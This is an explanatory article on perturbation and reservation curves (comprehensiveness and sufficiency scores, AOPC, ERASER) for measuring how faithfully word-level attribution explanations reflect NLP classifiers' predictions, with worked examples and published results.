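# Perturbation and reservation curves for measuring the faithfulness of rationale explanations in NLP models

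## What the curves are meant to test

Perturbation curves and reservation curves test whether the words highlighted to explain a text model's output are the words the model relied on. To draw a perturbation curve, a researcher deletes the highlighted words in order of importance and records the model's output after each deletion. For a reservation curve, the researcher keeps only the highlighted words and records the output again. If the model relied on those words, its output should fall quickly on the perturbation curve and stay high on the reservation curve.

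*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives a typical example. A negative film review calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and grants that he can be hilarious, then complains that the film has none of that humor. A neural network classified the review as positive, and an explanation method marked "funniest" and "hilarious" as important to that prediction. Most readers will think the network relied on the praise and failed to account for the complaint. They may be right, but they find this interpretation convincing because of what the words mean to them, and the prediction could have depended on something else in the review. The explanation method is a separate procedure with its own approximations, so someone has to check its highlights against the network.

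### Where the highlights come from

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens (words, punctuation marks or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A classifier then outputs a probability for each class, here positive and negative, and the probabilities sum to one. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, and the curves usually track that probability.

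A feature attribution method gives every input token an importance score. The rationale, which is the set of words that the explanation highlights, can be built from the tokens with the highest scores. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) take either the top *k* tokens, wherever they appear, or the continuous span of *k* tokens with the highest total score.

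The scores can be computed in several ways. Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if a token's vector changed very slightly. Attention methods use the weights with which the network mixes information between positions. For BERT, a widely used language model, Jain and colleagues take the next-to-last layer's weights from a special classification marker to each word and average them over the layer's parallel attention heads. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes random subsets of words and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original text, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. Leave-one-out scoring deletes a single word and measures the change in output, which Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural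 Networks through Representation Erasure*, express as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

Some of these scores can be positive or negative. Li and colleagues found words whose removal improved the prediction, such as "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. Many gradient methods use only the size of the gradient, so their scores have no sign.

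None of these methods guarantees that the top-scoring words are the ones that mattered to the model's prediction. Attention is the clearest example. Jain and colleagues point out that in a network like BERT, the vector at any position can hold information from every other position. A high attention weight at the position of "hilarious" may therefore reflect the surrounding words as much as "hilarious" itself.

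All four methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a prediction the model has already made. The alternative is to build a model that predicts from its rationale alone. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) jointly trained a generator, which selects a few words from the text, and an encoder, which sees only those words and makes the prediction. In a beer review, for example, the rationale for a five-star appearance rating might be a phrase about the beer's ruby colour. They required a rationale to be short and to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The second requirement is the idea behind the reservation curve.

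Training the two components together is difficult because selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice, and gradients do not pass through it. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by using one model to read the whole text and supply importance scores, an extractor to turn the scores into snippets, and a separate classifier that learns only from the snippets. They call the result faithful by construction, and in one sense it clearly is, since the classifier cannot have used a word it never received. But this guarantee does not cover why the first model scored those words highly, or which words in a snippet the classifier relied on. Most deployed models read the whole input, so for them the only option is to test a post-hoc explanation from outside.

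### Faithfulness and plausibility

The curves are meant to test faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation could also list the words that people say they would rely on, which would make it entirely plausible but unrelated to the model.

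The second extreme is close to a common evaluation practice. Annotators highlight the words that justify the correct label, and an explanation scores well if it picks the same words. This cannot establish faithfulness, because the model may not rely on the same words people do. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. No annotator would highlight "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so an explanation that correctly named it would score poorly against human highlights.

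Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues observe that if an explanation marks "the" and "a" as important to a sentiment model, either the model really does rely on them or the explanation is wrong. The mismatch with human judgement is the same in both cases. Wrong predictions add another problem, because human highlights justify the correct label. For the Steve Martin review they would mark the complaint, but the explanation has to show why the network predicted "positive". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep both human judgements of explanation quality and human-provided gold labels out of faithfulness tests. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one.

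They extend the warning to tests of whether explanations help users, with an invented example. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon find the first kind more convincing, trust the system at the right times, and make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. This requires only a correlation between how good the highlights look and how often the model is right, and even a weak correlation is enough to produce some benefit.

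Agreement with human annotators is still worth measuring, as long as it isn't called faithfulness. Lei and colleagues report that about 96% of the words their best model selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention baseline. This is good evidence that the rationales make sense to readers, but their faithfulness depends on the model's architecture. The distinction still matters for newer models. *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey of explanation methods for language models by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, argues that scale and complexity widen the gap between convincing explanations and accurate ones.

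### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Much of the early debate treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Researchers would take a method such as attention, find a case where its explanation didn't match the model's behaviour, and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and think this line of work can only produce negative results. An explanation short enough to read only approximates what the model does, so the two must diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic will find those inputs.

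The argument shows that divergences exist, but not how common or large they are, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to use an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest that the answer could vary between models and tasks, so a method that works for film reviews might fail on question answering. It could also vary between inputs, so one might trust the explanation of a particular decision without trusting the method everywhere. They do not supply a measure, and leave its exact form as a challenge to the field.

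A curve is a natural candidate for measuring faithfulness because it gives a score for a single input, and averaging over many inputs gives a score for a model and task. It is harder to determine whether these scores are on a scale that allows comparison.

### Intervening on the input

Highlights that rank words by importance are claims about which words influenced the model's prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure as a "stress test" of such claims. If "funniest" and "hilarious" drove a positive prediction, deleting them should lower the probability of "positive" by more than deleting two random words would. Keeping only those two words should leave the probability roughly unchanged. Repeating both tests with more and more words, in the order the explanation ranks them, produces the two curves without anyone having to judge whether the words look like good reasons.

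The catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes removing the top-ranked features as a test of whether they are necessary to the prediction, and keeping only those features as a test of whether they are sufficient. The ERASER benchmark later standardized both measurements for text under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Perturbation curves started with images. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, an attribution method that passes a network's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the input pixels. To check the result on handwritten digits, they flipped pixels between black and white, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The prediction score dropped sharply, but it declined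 only slowly when they flipped the pixels with scores nearest zero.

They found that some of the highest-scoring pixels were blank background. The empty space on the left of a 3 is evidence that the digit is not an 8, and flipping the high-scoring background pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Comparison with a human outline of the digit, the image counterpart of a human highlight, would have marked those pixels as errors, so they decided against using outlines as the standard.

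Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the check into a general procedure for comparing attribution methods on photographs. They replaced small square patches with random pixel values, in decreasing order of relevance. The 100 steps altered 15.7% of each image. They averaged the fall in the classifier's score over all steps and images and called this the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). A steep early fall gives a large AOPC. They also replaced patches in random order as a baseline.

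LRP scored highest on all three of their image collections. More surprisingly, comparison with the random baseline showed that gradient scores did worse than random order on one collection. The images in that collection came from a different source than the classifier's training data, and Samek and colleagues suspect that gradients are unreliable in regions where the classifier has had little training.

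A year later, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) brought the same idea to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using a network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. They deleted a word by setting its vector to zero and tracked classification accuracy. On posts the network had classified correctly, deleting words in order of gradient score lowered accuracy faster than random deletion did, and deleting them in order of LRP score lowered it faster still.

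They then took posts the network had misclassified and deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true topic. Accuracy rose when the words were ranked by LRP, because its lowest scores are negative and mark words that count against the true topic. Deleting words in gradient order had less effect than deleting them at random. The gradient scores were squared and could not be negative, so the lowest ones marked words that had little influence either way. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) later reported the same pattern on three document classifiers, and *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) reported it on a recurrent network for sentiment.

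These text experiments needed the true label, both to compute the scores and to choose the deletion order. Nguyen instead explained and tracked the predicted class, whether or not it was correct, and measured both AOPC over the first ten deleted words and the share of a document's words that must be deleted before the prediction changes. For a neural network on film reviews, that share averaged 68% when words were deleted at random and about 6% when they were deleted in leave-one-out order. On newsgroup posts the figures were 89% and 27%, perhaps because a few strong words can determine the sentiment of a review, while evidence about topic is spread more widely. A score therefore depends on the task as well as on the explanation.

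Nguyen also showed the highlighted texts to crowdworkers and asked them to guess the model's output. Their success correlated only moderately with AOPC. The highest correlation in any group of documents was 0.37, and in one group the correlation was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In one review the highlights included "quentin" and "clint", names that the model had learned to associate with praise, and most workers guessed wrong. If faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties, a loose correlation is to be expected and does not count against the deletion test.

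Scoring words one by one and then deleting them in order assumes that each word contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption as a premise of the whole family of methods, but do not endorse it. It fails for a phrase like "not funny", where the effect of "funny" depends on "not". Deletion also leaves broken text of a kind the model may never have been trained on, a problem with a large literature.

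The curves measure how the input affects the output, but they do not examine the computation in between. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list by entirely different steps. Similarly, two classifiers that gave the same output for every input, including every altered one, would produce identical curves for the same ranking of words, even if they worked differently inside. For the Steve Martin review, a steep curve would be good evidence that the positive prediction depended on "funniest" and "hilarious", but it would not show whether the network had just added up cheerful words or had parsed the sentences and misjudged what the praise was about.

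## How to draw and score the two curves

Drawing either curve requires a model's prediction, a ranking of the input words by their importance to that prediction, and shortened versions of the text to run through the model. In an invented example, a classifier labels the film review "dull plot but superb acting" positive with probability 0.90, and an attribution method ranks its words, from most to least important, as superb, acting, but, plot, dull.

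### The procedure

1. Run the model on the full text and note the class it predicts. Every later reading is the probability of that same class, even if another class overtakes it. Without "superb", the probability of "positive" falls to 0.40 and the classifier switches to "negative" at 0.60. The curve has to show 0.40, because plotting the winning class would make a drop of 0.50 look like a drop of 0.30.
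2. Sort the tokens by importance score, highest first, with a fixed rule for ties, such as left to right. If the scores have signs, sort by the signed value and not by its size. "Dull" counts against a positive verdict, so it belongs at the bottom. Sorting by size could put it near the top, and deleting it early would push the probability up.
3. Choose how many tokens to remove. A short text allows a full grid, meaning every number from zero to all of them. Long texts usually get a handful of percentages.
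4. For each size *k*, build one text without the top *k* tokens and another with only those tokens, in their original order. The example simply deletes words, though putting a mask token or something else in their place can change the score.
5. Run the model on all the shortened texts and plot the probability against *k*. The texts that lack the top words give the perturbation curve, and the texts that contain nothing else give the reservation curve.
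6. Subtract each probability from the original 0.90 and average the differences. To score an attribution method on a whole dataset, average again over the texts.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) formally state these rules, including the fixed class and the fixed tie-break, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Their version can track either the class's probability or its logit, the raw number a network computes before converting its outputs to probabilities. Log-probabilities are another option, mostly for generative models.

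The procedure also requires choosing a unit to remove. Tokenizers often split an uncommon word into pieces, and deleting one piece leaves a fragment. In *DocXEval*, a study of models that read forms, receipts and other documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) rank and remove whole words. They average the scores of a word's pieces, so that a word doesn't rise in the ranking merely because the tokenizer split it. They never remove the special markers that the model adds to its input.

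### ERASER's formulas

The usual formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Write m(x) for the probability of the predicted class on the full text x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the text without the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

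High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count as evidence of faithfulness. The name "sufficiency" is unfortunate, because a rationale that comes closer to being sufficient gets a lower score.

Both formulas need a rationale of a definite size. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. They had to fix the size because a long enough rationale passes both tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) gives the extreme case of a rationale that consists of the entire text. Keeping only the rationale leaves the input unchanged, and deleting it removes the whole input, so it passes both tests without showing which words mattered.

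That paper's remedy is to remove tokens from the rationale step by step and measure how both scores decline. A padded rationale loses sufficiency slowly because most of the removed tokens contributed nothing. The paper plots the results as a "sufficiency curve" and a "comprehensiveness curve". Such names are far more common than "reservation curve", a rare term for the curve of kept words.

DeYoung and colleagues also average over several sizes, an idea they adapted from the AOPC that Samek and colleagues had used on photographs. They take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, call each of these a bin, and compute:

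comprehensiveness AOPC = (1 / (B + 1)) × Σ [m(x) − m(x∖rₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, B

Here B is the number of bins, which is five, and rₖ contains all the tokens up to and including bin k. The rationale r₀ is empty, so the k = 0 term compares the full text with itself. DeYoung and colleagues define the other average only as analogous, which gives:

sufficiency AOPC = (1 / (B + 1)) × Σ [m(x) − m(rₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, B

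Both averages are called AOPC, but a good explanation should score high on one and low on the other. "An AOPC of 0.4" could therefore describe a good explanation or a bad one, so the full names are clearer.

### The review worked through

With five words a full grid is easy, so *k* runs from 0 to 5 and each average has six terms.

| *k* | Top *k* removed | Probability | Drop | Only top *k* kept | Probability | Drop |
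|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dull plot but superb acting | 0.90 | 0.00 | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | dull plot but acting | 0.40 | 0.50 | superb | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | dull plot but | 0.35 | 0.55 | superb acting | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 3 | dull plot | 0.30 | 0.60 | but superb acting | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 4 | dull | 0.25 | 0.65 | plot but superb acting | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| 5 | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.40 | dull plot but superb acting | 0.90 | 0.00 |

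The drops from removal add up to 2.70, so the comprehensiveness AOPC is 2.70/6 = 0.45. The drops from keeping add up to 0.38, so the sufficiency AOPC is 0.38/6 = 0.063. Most of the effect comes from "superb". Deleting it lowers the probability of the positive class by more than half, and keeping only that word brings the probability back to 0.85.

The perturbation curve rises at the end, from 0.25 to 0.50. The last word removed is "dull", which was lowering the probability of the positive class, and removing it leaves the classifier with no text. This classifier gives the two classes equal probability on an empty text, but another might strongly favour one.

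Three of the sufficiency drops are negative. The classifier is more confident given only "superb acting" than given the full review, because the full review also contains "dull". DeYoung and colleagues discuss negative comprehensiveness, where the model becomes more confident after the rationale is removed, and regard it as a sign that the rationale wasn't the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency is harder to interpret. If lower is better, "plot but superb acting" at −0.03 scores better than the complete review at zero, so leaving out opposing evidence improves the score. But if a rationale is supposed to reproduce the model's output, a confidence of 0.93 is as far off as 0.87.

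The ambiguity also appears in the source code of ferret, a Python library that computes both scores. The code marks lower sufficiency AOPC as better and gives the minimum as −1, but lists the best value as 0.

Negative drops also cancel positive ones in an average. Shanklin and colleagues describe a related metric for numerical features, the prediction gap, which avoids this by taking the absolute value of every change. Using absolute values for the kept words of the review would raise the average from 0.063 to 0.087.

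### Which end points to count

Papers differ on whether the average should include the untouched text and the empty one. Samek and colleagues include the untouched text, as does ERASER's formula. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) and *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) start with the first removal. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) computes a geometric area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and so gives the two end points half weight. On the review, these choices lead to quite different numbers.

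| Terms in the average | Comprehensiveness AOPC | Sufficiency AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 to 5 | 0.450 | 0.063 |
| *k* = 1 to 5 | 0.540 | −0.004 |
| *k* = 1 to 4 | 0.575 | −0.005 |
| *k* = 0 to 5, trapezoidal rule | 0.500 | 0.036 |

For comprehensiveness, the *k* = 0 term is always zero, so leaving it out only changes the divisor, which raises a positive score. For sufficiency, the *k* = 0 term is the drop on the empty text. In the review, that term (0.40) is larger than the sum of all six (0.38), so leaving it out changes the score from slightly positive to slightly negative.

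The choice among the four conventions doesn't matter when comparing two rankings of the same text under the same model. Both rankings share the same full text and empty text, so all four conventions put the rankings in the same order. Problems arise when comparing numbers from different papers, or models that give different outputs on an empty text.

### Keeping the top words means deleting the rest

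The two curves look like separate experiments, but on a full grid they are the same experiment on opposite rankings. In a text of *n* tokens, keeping the top *k* is the same act as deleting the bottom *n* − *k*. To keep only "superb acting", one deletes "dull", "plot" and "but". Now turn the ranking upside down, so that it reads dull, plot, but, acting, superb. The three deleted words are the first three in this reversed ranking. In general:

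m(top *k* kept) = m(first *n* − *k* tokens of the reversed ranking deleted)

As *k* goes from 0 to *n*, the number *n* − *k* goes from *n* down to 0. The sufficiency sum for the original ranking and the comprehensiveness sum for the reversed one therefore contain the same terms in opposite order. Dividing both by *n* + 1 gives the identity:

sufficiency AOPC of a ranking = comprehensiveness AOPC of the reversed ranking

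In the table, deleting words in the order dull, plot, but, acting, superb gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.93, 0.92, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.50. The drops from 0.90 are 0, −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, which again add up to 0.38.

Edin and colleagues define sufficiency as comprehensiveness with the order reversed. In one of their examples, a model adds up four inputs, all equal to 1, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The weights are the true importance scores, so the correct ranking is known. Removing the inputs with the largest weights first gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. Removing those with the smallest weights first gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.50. A correct ranking can therefore have a sufficiency AOPC of 0.50, far from zero, because the average includes steps at which hardly any of the input is left.

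The identity holds only if both experiments treat removed words the same way and both averages cover the same end points. Edin and colleagues leave the untouched text out of both averages, so the identity still holds for them. It fails if one score averages over 1 to 5 deleted words and the other over 1 to 5 kept words, because the first average then omits the untouched text and the second omits the empty text. For the review, the two scores would then be 0.076 and −0.004 instead of being equal.

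The second score is redundant if a model adds up a separate contribution from each word. By the same algebra, the drop from deleting the top *k* words and the drop from keeping only those words then add up, at every *k*, to the full fall from the whole text to the empty one. With the *k* = 0 term included, the scores for the four-input model are 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to its full fall of 1.00, so either score determines the other. The words in the review interact, so its scores add up to 0.513 rather than its full fall of 0.40, and each score carries information that the other lacks. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

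### The area between two deletion orders

Most-relevant-first order (MoRF) deletes the most important words first, and least-relevant-first order (LeRF) deletes the least important first. The MoRF curve is the ordinary perturbation curve, and the LeRF curve is the reservation curve read from right to left. A good ranking should make the MoRF curve fall early and the LeRF curve fall late. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* defines the area between perturbation curves (ABPC) as the average gap between the two.

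For the review, the gaps after 0 to 5 deletions are 0, 0.53, 0.57, 0.62, 0.60 and 0. Their sum is 2.32, and dividing by six gives 0.387. On a full grid, this average always equals the comprehensiveness AOPC minus the sufficiency AOPC, here 0.450 − 0.063. Both curves start at the full text and end at the empty text, so the end points add nothing to the sum and affect only the divisor. The KernelSHAP paper divides by the number of removals, here five, which would give 0.464.

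The difference has the advantage of a natural zero. Reversing a random ranking produces another random ranking, so the two curves coincide on average. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* uses the difference as its main score and computes the random reference from two independent random orders, which should give a value close to zero. However, it stops both curves at 20% of the tokens. Its LeRF curve therefore shows the effect of removing the least important fifth of the text, but not of keeping only a few top words, so the difference is no longer comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

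Work on images often uses a score that nearly equals the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the most important parts first, so it is effectively a reservation curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. This would equal the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves if both curves used the same filler for missing parts. But the paper sets deleted regions to zero and starts its insertions from a blurred image, so the two curves use different "empty" inputs and the equality is only approximate.

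Subtracting also discards information. A difference of 0.387 could come from a comprehensiveness AOPC of 0.45 and a sufficiency AOPC of 0.063, or from 0.70 and 0.313. In the second case, removing the top words damages the prediction badly, but those words support it poorly on their own. It seems better to report both scores and let readers subtract.

### What bins change

A full grid requires many model runs for long texts. The longest documents in ERASER, reports of medical trials, average 4,761 tokens, so drawing both curves for one of them would take about 9,500 runs. With five bins, the model runs on only five shortened texts for each curve, plus the full text and perhaps the empty one.

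The drawback is that the reversal identity no longer holds. For comprehensiveness, ERASER's bins remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. For sufficiency, they keep those same percentages, so they remove 99, 95, 90, 80 and 50%. The two scores therefore share only the 50% removal level, with comprehensiveness measured on texts missing at most half their tokens and sufficiency on texts missing at least half. Reversing the ranking doesn't turn one score into the other, because comprehensiveness would then remove the bottom 1 to 50%, while sufficiency removes the bottom 50 to 99%.

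Concentrating on small rationales makes sense because an explanation that highlights 80% of a text isn't much use. Samek and colleagues similarly altered only the first 100 patches of each photograph because they were not interested in the order of the irrelevant regions. But the two averages from ERASER's bins are not on a common scale, so a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09 do not mean that one effect is twice as large as the other.

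ERASER also gives its five bins equal weight, although they are unevenly spaced. Three of them lie at or below 10% of the tokens. Under the trapezoidal rule, those three would get 29% of the weight, and the 20% and 50% bins would get 70%. ERASER's AOPC is therefore an average of a few readings, not an area as its name suggests, and it depends heavily on the top-ranked tokens.

Short texts require a rounding rule, and the choice affects the scores. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, one of ERASER's datasets, average 16 tokens, so the top 1% is about a sixth of a token and the top 5% is still less than one. In the five-word review, rounding up turns the five bins into 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 words, and rounding down turns them into 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. For the same model and ranking, with the *k* = 0 term included, rounding up gives a comprehensiveness AOPC of 0.43 and a sufficiency AOPC of 0.10, while rounding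 down gives 0.18 and 0.27.

Other papers use different bins. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses only 10, 20 and 50%, which gives larger rationales more weight. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), a critique of how researchers evaluate explanations of image models, objects more broadly that users have to choose such settings themselves. Large steps save computation but give coarse curves that are hard to tell apart, and the right setting depends on the data. The paper concludes that scores from different datasets, and possibly from different models, are not comparable.

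### ERASER's first results

DeYoung and colleagues used their bins to compare token rankings from attention, gradients and LIME with random rankings, averaging the random scores over 10 runs. The results are now of historical interest. The classifiers fed BERT's output into a smaller recurrent network, except on the two datasets with very long documents, where older word vectors called GloVe replaced BERT. Two datasets show the range of outcomes. Movies contains film reviews averaging 774 tokens. In e-SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

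| Dataset | Ranking | Comprehensiveness AOPC (higher is better) | Sufficiency AOPC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Movies | Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Movies | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Movies | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

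On Movies, all three methods beat random ranking on both scores, and LIME did best. Deleting LIME's top words lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. Keeping only its top words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words. Attention matched the annotators' highlights most closely, with an agreement score of 0.417, compared with 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random ranking, so an evaluation based on those highlights would have ranked attention first.

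The random rows also show how much the bins matter. A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, so by the reversal identity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would be equal for random rankings on a full grid, apart from sampling noise. On Movies they are 0.058 and 0.330. The whole gap arises because the bins for comprehensiveness remove up to half of a review, while those for sufficiency remove at least half.

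On e-SNLI, attention beat random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but did worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). Deleting the words with the most attention did slightly more damage than deleting random words, but keeping only those words was clearly worse than keeping random ones. Computing only comprehensiveness would have made attention look slightly better than random. All the sufficiency scores on this dataset are high, probably because the texts are so short. Even the largest bin keeps only about eight of the 16 tokens, spread over two sentences that the model has to compare.

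LIME had the best score on both measures in six of the seven datasets. It has an advantage in this kind of test because it computes its scores from the model's responses to texts with missing words. Gradients came first on both measures in the seventh dataset, Evidence Inference, which consists of medical trial reports. The differences in comprehensiveness there were small. Gradients scored 0.046 and random ranking scored −0.001.

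On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random ranking scored 0.000 and 0.005. Either the output barely depended on which words were present, or its rises and falls cancelled out in the average. The classifier also did poorly on the task. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, was 0.471. DeYoung and colleagues found that scores tended to differ only marginally between rankings when the model was weak. If the output hardly responds to the text, any ranking will produce flat curves, so a low comprehensiveness score is not evidence against the explanation.

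### What the software leaves to the user

With a library such as ferret, users don't have to write the deletion loop, but they still have to make most of the choices. They name the class for which ferret evaluates an explanation, so they have to make sure it is the predicted one. They also set the removal sizes and choose whether the rationale consists of the top *k* tokens, a percentage of the tokens, or every token above a cut-off score. Other options control whether the rationale can include tokens with negative scores and whether ferret deletes or masks the chosen tokens.

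Some of the remaining conventions are visible only in the code. ferret takes a plain mean over the sizes and has no zero-token term, so its scores differ from those of ERASER's printed formula even with identical bins. It also skips a size if the rationale is the same as the previous one. In the five-word review, with ERASER's percentages rounded up, only the one-word and three-word rationales would count, and the comprehensiveness AOPC would be 0.55 instead of 0.43. Skipping repeats is sensible because deleting "superb" four times gives the same result each time, but short and long texts in the same dataset are then averaged over different numbers of sizes.

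After removing tokens, ferret turns the rest back into text, which the model tokenizes again. If a removed token was only part of a word, the remaining pieces may join or split differently, so the model may receive tokens that were not in the original input.

A text may have no rationale at any size, for instance when the user admits only positive scores and the text has none. ferret then returns 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency without running the model on any shortened text. These fixed penalty values enter a dataset average along with the real measurements unless the user filters them out.

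## Which curve to use: removing the rationale or keeping it

An explanation that highlights "awful" in a negative review could mean that the prediction depends on the word (necessity) or that the word is enough for the prediction (sufficiency). The perturbation curve tests necessity, and the reservation curve tests sufficiency. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) call these notions "the building blocks of all successful explanations" and complain that research on explaining AI has applied them inconsistently.

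The two claims are often true together, but one can be true without the other when words duplicate each other or work only in combination. The curves therefore measure different things.

### Two cases where the scores split

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative if it contains "awful", "terrible" or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither. The review contains both, and the rationale is "awful". Keeping only "awful" leaves the probability at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. Deleting "awful" also leaves it at 0.95, because "terrible" is still there. Comprehensiveness is therefore also 0, the same score a word with no influence would get.

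In a second review, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 if both "not" and "good" are present, and 0.10 otherwise. The rationale is "not". Deleting it lowers the probability by 0.80, which is a good comprehensiveness score, but keeping only "not" lowers it by the same amount, which is a bad sufficiency score.

| Words in the text | Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
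|---|---|---|---|
| awful, terrible | awful | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| awful, terrible | awful, terrible | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| not, good | not | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| not, good | not, good | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In the first review, "awful" is real evidence for the classifier, but the text contains other evidence for the same verdict. It would be a mistake to call the highlight wrong or to tell the reviewer that cutting "awful" would change the verdict. The next step is to add words to the rationale until comprehensiveness rises.

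In the second review, the prediction does depend on "not", but the highlight omits the word it negates. A user who computed only comprehensiveness might conclude that the classifier treats "not" as negative by itself. The fix is to add words to the highlight until sufficiency approaches zero.

Each score fails to detect one kind of omission from the rationale. Sufficiency stays at 0 if the rationale leaves out "terrible", and comprehensiveness stays at 0.80 if the rationale leaves out "good".

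When words contribute separately, the two scores add up to the full fall from the whole text to the empty one, so comparing their sum with the full fall gives a quick check on whether they do. A sum well below the full fall suggests duplicate evidence outside the rationale, as with "awful", where the sum is 0 and the full fall is 0.85. A sum well above it suggests words that depend on each other, as with "not", where the sum is 1.60 and the full fall is 0.80. The check requires one extra model run, on the empty text.

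However, probabilities can make evidence look duplicated when the model is adding it up. For example, a model that adds log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), might start at a probability of 0.10, reach 0.95 with either "awful" or "terrible", and reach 0.9997 with both. Deleting one word then lowers the probability by only 0.05, although it removes half of what the two words contributed to the log-odds. Tracking log-odds instead would show the loss.

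Duplicates and combinations also limit what any ranking can achieve. The two words in each review are interchangeable, so both rankings produce the same curves. Averaged over rationale sizes of zero, one and two words, the comprehensiveness AOPC is 0.28 for "awful, terrible" and 0.53 for "not good". The lower score is due to the text and the model, so it isn't evidence against the attribution method.

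### When people's own highlights fail

Real data contain both patterns. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* applied the two tests to words that people had highlighted, using six datasets and four kinds of model. The human rationales often failed at least one test. The paper reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, but the figures here follow ERASER, where lower is better.

One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the human rationale covered only one. The rationale's sufficiency was 0 and its comprehensiveness was 0.001, almost exactly the "awful" case. In a fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the text gave the album's release date. The human rationale omitted the album's title. Keeping only the rationale lowered the probability by 0.995, and deleting the rationale lowered it by 0.224.

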